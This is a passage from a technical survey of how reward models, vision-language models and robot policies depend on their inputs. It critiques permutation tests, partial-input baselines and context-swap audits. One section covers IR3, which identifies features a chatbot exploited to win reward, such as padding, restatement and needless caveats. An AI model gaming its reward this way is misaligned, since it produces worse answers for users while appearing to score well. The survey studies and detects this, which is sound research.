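This reward might not depend on the question. A long random identifier is almost impossible to predict without the document and easy to copy from it, so quoting one might earn a high reward whether or not it is relevant. To test this, Yu and colleagues put two facts with random identifiers in the same document, then switched the question from one fact to the other while keeping the document and both quotations fixed. The relevant quotation got the higher reward under both questions in every example, including after the two facts swapped places.

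Both questions suit the document and both quotations are plausible responses, but the correct ranking of the quotations reverses when the question changes. An offset that depends only on the question cannot change the ranking. The test also checks whether the ranking changes in the right direction. However, the test is easy. A question that names a fact shares words with the sentence containing that fact, so a reward model might pass by matching words alone.

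Irrelevant quotations could still get positive rewards. In an illustration from the same paper, an irrelevant but predictable sentence got 0.38, and the target sentence got 0.91. The total reward for quotations is their average, so quoting both instead of only the target would lower it from 0.91 to 0.645. The difference between the rewards for relevant and irrelevant quotations therefore matters more here than whether they are positive.

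Yu and colleagues do not say how many examples the 100% figure is based on. With 20 examples, a 100% success rate would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 86%. With 300, the lower limit would be 99%.

### Robot progress models and the current subtask

For robots, the missing context may be something that happened earlier. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied progress reward models, which estimate from images how much of a task a robot has completed. If the task is to press a button eight times, the third press looks much like the sixth. If the robot must return blocks to their original places, the current image may not show where each block came from.

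They collected 120 recordings of 24 such tasks and divided them by hand into 552 subtasks. Five models first received the instruction for the whole task, then the instruction for the current subtask. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Whole-task instruction | Subtask instruction, true starting point | Subtask instruction, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
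| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| RoboMeter | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

In the middle column, errors fell by 77% to 82%, and estimates improved on 93.3% of subtask intervals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can estimate progress well but lack the right context.

That comparison gives the models a better instruction, but it also places each estimate at the true position of the subtask. In a task with five equal subtasks and steady progress within each, a model that ignored both the video and the instruction and always answered "halfway through the current subtask" would have an average error of only 5 points, and its estimates would have a rank correlation of 0.98 with time. The recordings average 4.6 subtasks each, so knowing the true position could account for most of the improvement.

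The last column is more informative because each subtask's estimate starts where the model's previous estimate ended, so earlier errors carry over. There, error falls by 7% for ProgressLM, the smallest reduction, and by 70% for Robo-Dopamine and TOPReward, the largest. These models still receive the correct subtask boundaries. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the instruction by keeping the boundaries and starting points fixed and supplying the instruction for a different subtask.

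Zhang and colleagues also paired recordings with instructions from an unrelated domain, so the correct progress was always zero. ProgressLM, Robo-Dopamine and TOPReward deviated from zero by 25, 49 and 33 points on average. VLAC scored exactly zero, but this does not show that it recognised the mismatch, because its estimate ended at −63.8 even with the correct instruction. Testing a model under both the correct and the wrong context prevents this misreading of a zero score.

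The group then built a system in which general vision-language models identify the current subtask and pass it to RoboMeter. This reduced RoboMeter's error from 25.4 to 9.3 without hand-written annotations. The whole system never reported progress under the unrelated instructions. The tests with mismatched instructions and recordings used only 15 examples in total, including recordings that stopped early and recordings with extra steps.

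### Uncertainty and formal tests

Most of these papers report little about uncertainty. Xu and colleagues give no error bars. Mao and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, which are small compared with the RewardBench gains. But on one chatbot benchmark, a policy trained with their reward model had a win rate of 40.6% (standard deviation 1.2 points), against 39.5% (0.6 points) for RRM, and three runs are too few to tell these win rates apart. Yu and colleagues repeat their main benchmark with three random seeds for generating answers, but they use a single trained model, so the spread does not include variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues mention bootstrap intervals only when they check that running their system in parallel does not change its accuracy.

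A formal test would matter most for the claim that removing a maths question has little effect. Suppose removal changes whether the selected solution is correct on 10% of questions in the two hardest benchmarks, 5% in MATH500 and 2% in GSM8K. Given the sizes of those benchmarks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.6 points. The 95% interval around the observed loss of 0.4 points would run from a gain of about 0.8 to a loss of about 1.6. Selection added 2.1 points with the question present, so removing the question could eliminate most of that benefit. An equivalence test with a margin of half a point would therefore not establish that the two conditions are equivalent.

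Because these experiments are paired, a permutation test can randomly flip the sign of each question's change in accuracy. For the robot models, it should flip the signs for a whole task together, since each task supplies five recordings and many subtasks. Reward Auditor, a framework for testing reward models, applies permutation tests to their scores.

For the larger effects, such as the reversed rankings in *LongR*, a p-value would add little because the change is already obvious. It would be more useful to report confidence intervals for how often the ranking reverses correctly, and results for harder questions that word matching cannot answer.

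## Permutation tests run on reward models

In *Reward Auditor* (ICML 2026), Zang, Wei and colleagues apply permutation tests to 26 reward models. They change prompts or responses in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as adding typos, and test whether the model becomes less confident in the response people preferred. They call a model "suitable" for a kind of change if its average confidence falls by no more than a tolerable margin.

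### Flipping signs

Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$ that the model gives to the preferred response. For $N$ response pairs, the test has five steps:

1. Compute the confidence $M_i$ for each original pair.
2. Make the change and compute the new confidence $M'_i$.
3. Take the drops $D_i = M_i - M'_i$ and compute $t = \bar{D}\sqrt{N}/s$, where $s$ is their standard deviation.
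4. Flip the sign of each drop with probability 1/2 and recompute $t$. Repeat this many times.
5. Count the repetitions in which $t$ is at least as large as in the real data, and use the usual permutation formula to get the p-value.

If the change makes no systematic difference, the labels "original" and "changed" are interchangeable within each pair. Swapping them turns a drop of 0.15 into a rise of 0.15, so the test flips signs. Dividing by $s$ doesn't affect the p-value, because flipping signs leaves the squares of the drops unchanged. As *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) notes for a similar test, the scaled and unscaled statistics rank the sign patterns in the same order.

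The effect size is $\bar{D}/s$, known as Cohen's $d$. It depends on both the average size of the drops and their consistency across pairs. If confidence falls by an average of one percentage point, with a standard deviation of one point, $d$ is 1. If it falls by an average of ten points, with a standard deviation of 40, $d$ is 0.25.

Zang and colleagues define the margin as a tolerable fall in average confidence, but their decision rule compares it with $d$, which has different units. In one experiment, they set the margin to the largest nonsignificant effect among ten models. Since $t = d\sqrt{N}$, a margin chosen that way mostly repeats the significance test. A margin in percentage points, fixed before the audit, would be easier to defend.

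Confidence also saturates as the score gap grows. It falls by 15 points when the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, but by only 0.4 points when the gap shrinks from 6 to 5. A model that gives widely spaced scores can therefore look stable even if its gaps change a lot.

### Controlling false discoveries

With 26 models, ten kinds of change and five sets of prompts, the audit involves 1,300 tests. If no change had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 65 false alarms.

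The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all rejections (Li and Barber, 2016, *Multiple testing with the structure adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg algorithm*). The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/n$, and rejects the null hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values.

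Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024 and 0.04, and four above 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the fifth p-value is below its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.025. The sixth is above its threshold of 0.03, and the last four are also above theirs, so the procedure rejects five null hypotheses. The Bonferroni correction, which rejects only hypotheses with p-values of at most 0.005, would reject two. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

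Zang and colleagues adapt a version by Li and Barber that divides each threshold by the estimated probability that the null is true. If half of the response-side changes seem harmless, their thresholds double. This raises power where real effects are common, but it can push the false discovery rate above $\alpha$. Li and Barber's bound on this excess is small when there are many tests and the weights have little freedom to fit the data. With the ten tests for a single model, the bound Zang and colleagues state exceeds 100% even with the most favourable constants, so it places no limit on the false discovery rate, though the true rate may still be close to 5%.

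### The audit of 26 models

The main results are for the chat prompts of RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The reported accuracy changes are all multiples of 1/129, so there were apparently 129 pairs.

| Part changed | Change | Models with a significant drop, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt | Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt | Random username at the end | 12 |
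| Prompt | Random web link at the end | 13 |
| Prompt | Typos | 11 |
| Response | Longer version | 4 |
| Response | Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Response | Synonyms | 20 |
| Response | Translation | 22 |
| Response | Translation, longer and in Markdown | 11 |

Response-side changes produced 66 significant drops in 130 tests, and prompt-side changes produced 41. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models may have overfitted to particular styles and wordings. They report that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of change, but by the significance marks in their table, 15 models had drops of both kinds and 22 had at least one drop. Drops were much rarer outside chat, with 28 in 260 tests on mathematics and 16 in 260 on code.

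The significance marks don't always follow the effect sizes. An effect of 0.109 is marked significant for one model, while an effect of 0.192 is not for another. With equal numbers of pairs, the larger effect should normally have the smaller p-value. Thresholds that vary between tests could explain this, but the stated definition of the marks uses fixed levels.

Some of the response-side changes also affected the quality of the response. In one published example, a solution correctly works out that the 23rd of a month beginning on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the "longer version" concludes that it is a Wednesday. In another, an answer calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the version with synonyms drops the mistake. A good reward model should change its scores in both cases. Translation is questionable too, because someone who asks a question in English usually wants an answer in English.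 The frequency of such errors is unknown, so the counts are weaker evidence of a contrast between prompt-side and response-side changes than they appear.

The results also depend on the choice of pairs. Lengthening the responses caused a significant drop in four models on RM-Bench's chat prompts and in 20 models on RewardBench's.

### Does the measured risk predict worse policies?

To find out whether these drops matter in training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each one to train two chatbots, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of changes as in the audit. GPT-5 then compared the two chatbots' answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the chatbot trained on changed data was −0.881. The correlation between the change in the reward model's accuracy and that win rate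 was only −0.261 (p = 0.47).

Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. If all five high-risk models led to lower win rates than all five low-risk models, but the order within each group was random, the expected correlation would still be −0.76. The evidence therefore supports a difference between the groups more strongly than a steady relationship between risk and win rate. The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because the researchers chose the models for their extreme risk values, not for extreme changes in accuracy.

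The win rate compares each chatbot with its own clean counterpart, so it measures how much the changed data hurt performance, not which reward model produced the best chatbot. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt could produce two equally bad chatbots and a win rate near 50%.

### Prompt-blind models and rising confidence

*Reward Auditor* tests whether models' preferences are unaffected by changes that should not matter. Depending on the right context also means following what the prompt asks for, and testing that requires changes that should matter. A model whose preferences did not depend on the prompt would pass all five prompt-side tests, because every drop would be exactly zero. The prompt-side drops show that many models' preferences depend on the prompt, but on the wrong parts of it.

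The test is also one-sided, so it cannot detect changes that raise confidence. On prompts that a chatbot should refuse, putting the response into Markdown gave one model, ArmoRM, an effect of −1.887, a rise in confidence larger than any of the significant drops on those prompts. Zang and colleagues defend the one-sided test by arguing that a rise in confidence is not a risk that needs fixing.

The results for another model, FsfairX, are a good argument against that. When a random username followed a prompt that the chatbot should answer, the model's confidence in the right response fell, with an effect of 0.871. When it followed a prompt that the chatbot should refuse, confidence rose, with an effect of −0.892. The simplest explanation is that the username pushed the model towards refusals in both cases, but the audit counts only the first as a fault. A two-sided test would find both. (The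 one-sided rule may not have applied throughout. In the results for RewardBench 2's safety prompts, three large rises in confidence carry significance marks.)

Finding no significant drop is weak evidence of stability. With 129 pairs, a test at the 5% level would detect a true effect of 0.1 only about 30% of the time, even before correcting for multiple tests. An equivalence test would be a better basis for calling a model suitable.

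### When sign-flipping is valid

Zang and colleagues state the null hypothesis as an average drop of zero, then assume that under this null the drops have the same joint distribution after any sign flips. An average of zero does not imply this. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, use the same test as an example and show that it is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero.

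Suppose a change produces a drop of 0.1 in 90% of pairs and −0.9 in the other 10%, so the average drop is zero. With ten pairs, there is a 35% chance that all ten drops are 0.1. In that case, only one of the 1,024 sign patterns gives an average as high as the observed one, so the test rejects. A test at the 5% level therefore has a false-alarm rate of 35%.

Larger samples help. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a test of this kind reaches the right false-alarm rate in large samples even when the values are very skewed. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* proves a similar result for independent contributions, provided that no small group of them dominates. In the example, the false-alarm rate falls to about 9% with 129 pairs, or is about 3% if the skew runs the other way.

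Zang and colleagues found that real drops were far from normally distributed for most models and many changes, and they treat this as a reason to prefer sign-flipping to a t-test. Sign-flipping assumes a symmetric distribution, so their reasoning holds for heavy, symmetric tails but not for skew. As evidence of robustness, they report that their p-values correlate at 0.85 or more with those from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. But the Wilcoxon test also flips signs, of ranks instead of values, and relies on the same assumption.

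The paper also reports that the t-test's p-values barely correlate with the Wilcoxon test's for some changes. This is odd, because with 129 pairs the t-test and sign-flipping should nearly agree. Comparing a two-sided t-test with one-sided versions of the other tests would produce such a mismatch.

### A paired test of a context swap

The same procedure can test whether a model uses its prompt if the prompt is changed in a way that should matter. Suppose an auditor has eight questions, each with a correct long answer and a correct short one. Each question has two versions, one ending with a request for a detailed answer and the other for a brief one. The auditor records the model's confidence in the long answer under both versions.

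| Question | Detail requested | Brevity requested | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The drops add up to 1.50, and there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign their signs. With all signs positive, the sum would be 1.80, and making a drop negative lowers the sum by twice its size. An assignment therefore gives a sum of at least 1.50 only if its negative drops total 0.15 or less in size. Ten assignments do, including the real one, so $p = 10/256 \approx 0.039$ and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

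In *Reward Auditor*, rejecting the null hypothesis reveals a fault. In the swap test, the auditor hopes to reject it, because confidence in the long answer should fall when the prompt asks for brevity. A model that ignores the request has eight drops of zero, so every pattern ties and $p = 1$. A small audit makes a stability test easy to pass, but the swap test requires a rejection, so a small audit makes it harder to show that a good model uses the prompt.

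After a request for brevity, the model's confidence in the long answer falls by 19 points on average, but it drops below one half on only two of the eight questions, so the model still prefers the long answer on the other six. The auditor should report this 25% flip rate next to the p-value, because rejecting the null hypothesis does not by itself show that the model is good.

The one-sided test is reasonable because the meaning of the request fixes the direction in advance. A two-sided test would give $p = 20/256 \approx 0.078$, but it could also detect a model that does the opposite of what the prompt asks. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that the two-sided p-value for $F$ pairs is at least $2/2^F$, so at least six pairs are needed to reject at 5%. With so few pairs, the result also depends heavily on the symmetry assumption, and a real audit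 should use hundreds of pairs.

Both versions of each question end with an added request for a reason. If only one version had the request, confidence might fall just because the prompt had changed, as it did for many models when a username followed the prompt. An auditor who has to compare an original prompt with an edited one can also make a neutral edit of similar length and test whether the meaningful edit lowers confidence more.

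### Features of a reconstructed reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use a permutation test for a different purpose. They want to find out, without access to the original reward model, which features a chatbot learned to exploit during RLHF. They first train a new reward model to tell the chatbot's response apart from four that the same model wrote before RLHF. They then split each reward into contributions from separate features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

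The last step needs a set of about 100 to 500 "hacked" examples, responses that got high rewards for bad reasons such as padding. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues compute

$$H = \frac{\text{average contribution on hacked examples} - \text{average on all examples}}{\text{standard deviation on all examples}}$$

and flag features with $H$ above 2 and a positive average contribution on the hacked examples. To check that these are not flukes, they draw 1,000 random sets of ordinary examples, each as large as the hacked set, and compute $H$ for each. The p-value is the share of random sets with an $H$ at least as high as the real one, and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction follows. For a chatbot that had learned to write overlong answers, they flagged 22 features, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats.

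Their p-value leaves out the usual "+1", so it can be exactly zero, which passes the correction for multiple tests however few features have it. The lowest valid p-value with 1,000 draws is 1/1,001, and at least 2% of the features would have to reach it before the procedure could reject for any of them. That is more than 40 features, because the dictionary has many more features than the 2,048 dimensions of the network it describes.

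The features that Beigi and colleagues flagged are nevertheless unlikely to be flukes. With 100 hacked examples, an average two standard deviations above normal is about 20 standard errors above it. The greater problem is that hacked examples may come from different prompts than ordinary ones, and a feature that tracks their topic would also have a high $H$. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward only up to an offset that depends on the prompt, so a flagged feature could even reflect such an offset, which does not affect any preference. Comparing hacked and ordinary responses to the same prompts would remove both problems.

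*Reward Auditor*, *IR3* and the studies that removed or swapped prompts do not apply HSIC, KCI or a conditional randomisation test to a reward model's use of its prompt. An unnoticed audit may do so, but the published evidence on reward models and their prompts comes from changing the input directly.

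## Models trained with one input missing

All the experiments on reward models so far change the input of a trained model. Another method trains a second model without one part of the input and compares its accuracy with the full model's. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. If this partial-input model does nearly as well as the full one, the dataset barely requires the missing part.

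Running the full model without the input takes less work than retraining. However, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the unfamiliar format can itself change the predictions. Retraining without the input avoids this problem, but the retrained model is not the one under investigation.

The method became common in research on natural language inference. A model reads a premise and must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer depends on both sentences, yet on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, Feng and colleagues' classifier reached 70.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, against 88.3% with both. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their word choices differed by label. Contradictions,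 for example, often contained "no", "sleeping" or "cat".

### What the gap between the models measures

Let $Y$ be the label, $V$ the context that one model lacks, and $T$ the rest of the input. The lowest average log loss that any model can reach from $T$ alone is $H(Y \mid T)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $T$ is available. With both inputs it is $H(Y \mid T, V)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

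$$H(Y \mid T) - H(Y \mid T, V) = I(V; Y \mid T).$$

It is zero exactly when label and context are conditionally independent given the rest of the input, so comparing the two models is an informal test of conditional independence. Tansey and colleagues' holdout randomisation test has the same null hypothesis, and both tests concern the labels in the data rather than the output of a particular model.

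Trained models rarely reach the lowest possible loss, so the observed gap in loss can be too large or too small. Comparing accuracies instead of losses can also hide dependence on the missing input. Suppose the text alone makes response A the winner 75% of the time, and the image changes that chance to 95% or 55%, equally often. The models with and without the image should both always choose A, and both will be right 75% of the time, although the image supplies an average of 0.17 bits of information about each label.

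Accuracy comparisons also need a correction for guessing. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested a vision-language model on two benchmarks with and without images. Without the images, the model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. When the accuracy of random guessing is subtracted from every score, these figures fall to 27% and 66%.

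A large gap is evidence that the full model uses the context somehow, because it must be doing so if its accuracy is higher than any model could achieve without the context. We can't conclude this from a small gap.

### Text-only versions of multimodal reward models

A multimodal reward model scores an answer to a question about a picture. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built such models from InternVL2-8B, an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model, using three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer on held-out data from its own dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

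| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Models that never received an image were only 1.2 points less accurate on average. In POVID, the inserted errors often added descriptions unrelated to the question, so a model could identify a bad answer by its wording. Length was also a clue, since the preferred answer was the longer one in 68% of RLHF-V pairs but only 32% of POVID pairs. After Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, text-only accuracy fell only slightly, so the models must also have used subtler clues.

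These clues stopped working on other datasets. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the two datasets it had not trained on, the text-only versions did poorly, and the average accuracy of the standard models fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The standard model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. The amount of training data does not explain this, since a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, while the one trained on more than 16,000 from POVID averaged 53.9%.

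To find out whether the standard models relied on the same clues, the researchers used each text-only model to split the unfamiliar test sets into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly. The matching standard model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. This gap is better evidence that the models rely on the same clues than their similar accuracies are, because it concerns the standard model's own errors. But some pairs are mislabelled or hard for any model, and those would lower the standard model's accuracy on the second group even if it used images well. Testing the standard model with the wrong images would help separate the two explanations.

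Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each training pair the weight

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{full}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only loss is 2.0 and the full loss 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text does not settle. With the best possible average losses in place of the losses on one pair, $w$ would equal $1/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the image removes. The weight would then run from 1/2 when the image adds nothing to 1 when it determines the label.

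With this weighting, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones. The weaknesses found using the text-only models shrank in all six transfers between datasets. The reweighted models were also better at choosing among 64 candidate answers. On one benchmark, selecting answers with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while selecting them with the reweighted model raised it to 44.5.

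A reward model can also do well after text-only training without relying on a text shortcut. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on one preference dataset at a time and included the images in all multimodal tests. On one multimodal benchmark, the best text-only dataset gave 71.4% accuracy and the best multimodal dataset 69.8%. The model could already process images before this training, so it may have applied preferences learned from text to what the images contained. On pairs that test for false claims about an image, accuracy was much lower after training on text-only datasets (58% to 63%) than on multimodal ones (78% to 96%).

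### A robot policy that never received instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robots. They trained a policy on camera images alone and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the trials do not clearly show that instructions helped on average.

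A high average score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions. People usually record robot data by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so a policy can infer the task from the scene. The average also hides differences between tasks. On the four tasks that involved moving an object from a plate, the policy without instructions succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the full policy. On the six tasks that ended with closing a door or drawer, it did slightly better than the full policy, at 54.0% compared with 50.3%.

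LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, separates tasks by whether the scene reveals them. The researchers trained each policy on all four parts of LIBERO.

| LIBERO part | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Goal part, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so a policy that ignored its instructions could not succeed 97.4% of the time. The full policy must therefore have learned to use its instructions, even though it did not need them for most of its training data.

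Lian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that standard policies often ignore language. They support this with an inequality for the instruction $\ell$, the action $a$ and the scene $v$:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

If the scene determines the instruction, the right side of the inequality is zero, and the action cannot depend on the instruction once the scene is fixed. They infer that training cannot teach the policy to use language. But the inequality describes only the combinations that occur in the data, so a policy that would follow any instruction perfectly also satisfies it. The Request rule likewise showed no dependence in the obedient data.

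In their third experiment, they trained policies on recordings from real robots and tested them in a simulator. The policy trained without instructions had a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full policy, but it almost never succeeded in the simulator. The full policy succeeded 55.2% of the time. This is further evidence that the full policy didn't rely on vision alone, since a policy that did should also have failed.

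Lian and colleagues' training method compares predictions with and without the instruction, and encourages internal action representations that carry information about the instruction that the scene does not reveal. It raised success to 52.6% on RoboCasa and 66.5% in the simulator. Better grounding in language may explain these gains, but success rates alone cannot confirm it.

### "Can ignore" and "does ignore"

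The same dispute arose in natural language inference, where many researchers took high hypothesis-only scores as a sign that full models had not learned to reason from the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, moving the girl from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the answer from contradiction to entailment.

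Only the premise was edited, so a model that ignored it would have given its old answer. The full model gave the new correct answer on 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% accuracy on the ordinary test set. When the answer changed from neutral to entailment, it was correct only 42% of the time. The model clearly used the premise, but less reliably than its ordinary score suggests. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input model is a warning that full models might ignore context, but does not prove that they do.

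Elazar and colleagues replaced hand editing with random context swaps, which let them compare many datasets. They took examples for which a model had predicted some relation between two inputs, replaced one input with another example's, and counted how often the prediction changed. On MNLI, another inference dataset, one hypothesis-only model reached 62% accuracy, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label. Full models changed their predictions after only 47% to 82% of swaps. On reading comprehension, partial-input models beat the same kind of baseline by even more, 32 to 71 points, yet full models changed their predictions after more than 95% of swaps. Full models therefore often ignored the swapped input on MNLI but rarely did on reading comprehension, although partial-input models did well on both.

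Standard accuracy did not show the difference either. Adding swapped examples labelled "neutral" to the training data raised one model's rate of changed predictions on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. However, a model could pass this test just by checking whether the two sentences share words. Random swaps also sometimes produce related sentences. Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI for this reason, since only 70% of the swapped SNLI pairs they inspected were neutral.

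A partial-input model's failure can also mislead, because a shortcut may require both inputs. Feng and colleagues put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A full model could then get every answer right without understanding either sentence. Real data contain milder cases. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. Similarly, a response-only model would not expose the shortcut in a reward model that counts words shared by prompt and response, because that shortcut uses both inputs.

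*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that judge where an AI agent's attempt went wrong, repeats the warning that a successful partial-input model only shows that a clue exists. To test whether these models follow a clue, it moves the clue within a record and leaves the actual error in place.

An auditor of a reward model can combine the two methods by training a response-only model, finding response pairs that it ranks correctly, and editing each prompt so that the preference should reverse. The response-only model then gets every edited pair wrong because its input has not changed. The auditor measures how often the full model ranks the same two responses correctly under both prompts, which it cannot do without using the prompt. The auditor can also test pairs that the response-only model got wrong, to check whether the full model uses prompts mainly when the responses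 give no easy answer.

### Grey images and added captions

A model that uses images may not have learned to do so from the images in its training data. To test this, Ye and colleagues changed the images in training and in testing independently. They used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. Before this training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems when shown the diagrams and 9.0% when shown plain grey images instead. The table shows the gains in accuracy after training.

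| Supplied in training | Gain, real images in test | Gain, grey images in test |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.238 | 0.019 |
| Text derived from the image | 0.171 | 0.024 |
| No image | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| Grey image | 0.125 | 0.014 |

Training with grey images produced about half the gain that training with real images did, and nearly four fifths in a seven-billion-parameter model. The gains almost vanished when the test had no real images, so the trained models did use the diagrams. They had apparently become better at solving problems with visual abilities they already had. Learning to format answers does not explain the gain from grey images, because they also produced about half the gain on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer.

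The researchers then built a task that requires the image. Each picture is a graph with labelled points, and a typical question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Most pictures have a twin in which one relevant fact differs, such as the position of the lowest point, so the same question has a different answer. A deterministic model that ignores the picture cannot answer both correctly. After 100 training steps, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded graphs rose from 0.425 to 0.875, but it was zero with grey test images.

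After 30 steps, models trained on grey versions of these pictures had gained almost nothing. But those models could earn almost no reward for correct answers, so this result does not show whether equal reward can teach different skills. Another experiment tests this by comparing training on the real pictures alone with training on the same pictures plus a caption from which the model could read the answer. Both kinds of training reached an accuracy reward of about 0.97 or more. On the crowded graphs, tested without captions, accuracy rose by 0.323 after training on pictures alone and by only 0.120 after training with captions. Picture-only training did better in every repetition (95% interval for the difference: 0.163 to 0.243). Even when tested with captions, the caption-trained model reached at most 0.655, compared with about 0.748 for the picture-only model tested without them.

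The reward came from a program that checked answers, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the difference. An available shortcut was enough to change what the policy learned. The graphs are much simpler than natural photographs, and the size of the effect elsewhere is still unknown.

Ye and colleagues also mixed the graph questions with ordinary visual questions in training. Training on ordinary questions alone did not improve accuracy on the crowded graphs. When a third of the training questions were graph questions, that accuracy rose by 0.275, over 80% of the gain from using only graph questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The contradictory pairs that Mao and colleagues added for a similar purpose worked less well, perhaps because the pairs repeated a formulaic request, but the two studies also differ in model size and training method.

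## Robot policies given the wrong instruction

A partial-input comparison requires training a second model, but with a robot, researchers can keep the trained policy and the scene fixed, change only the instruction, and watch what the arm does. Most of these experiments use vision-language-action (VLA) models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *LA4VLA* that a demonstration can contain hundreds or thousands of images but usually has only one instruction.

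The usual benchmark is again LIBERO, where a program checks whether the simulated arm has completed its task. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | How the ten tasks differ | What identifies the task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | different goals in one scene | only the instruction |
| Object | a different grocery item goes into the basket, with its own set of other items nearby | the instruction or the layout |
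| Spatial | a black bowl starts in a different place but always goes on the plate | mostly the layout |
| Long | longer tasks, each in its own scene | the instruction or the scene |

### When the scene and the instruction disagree

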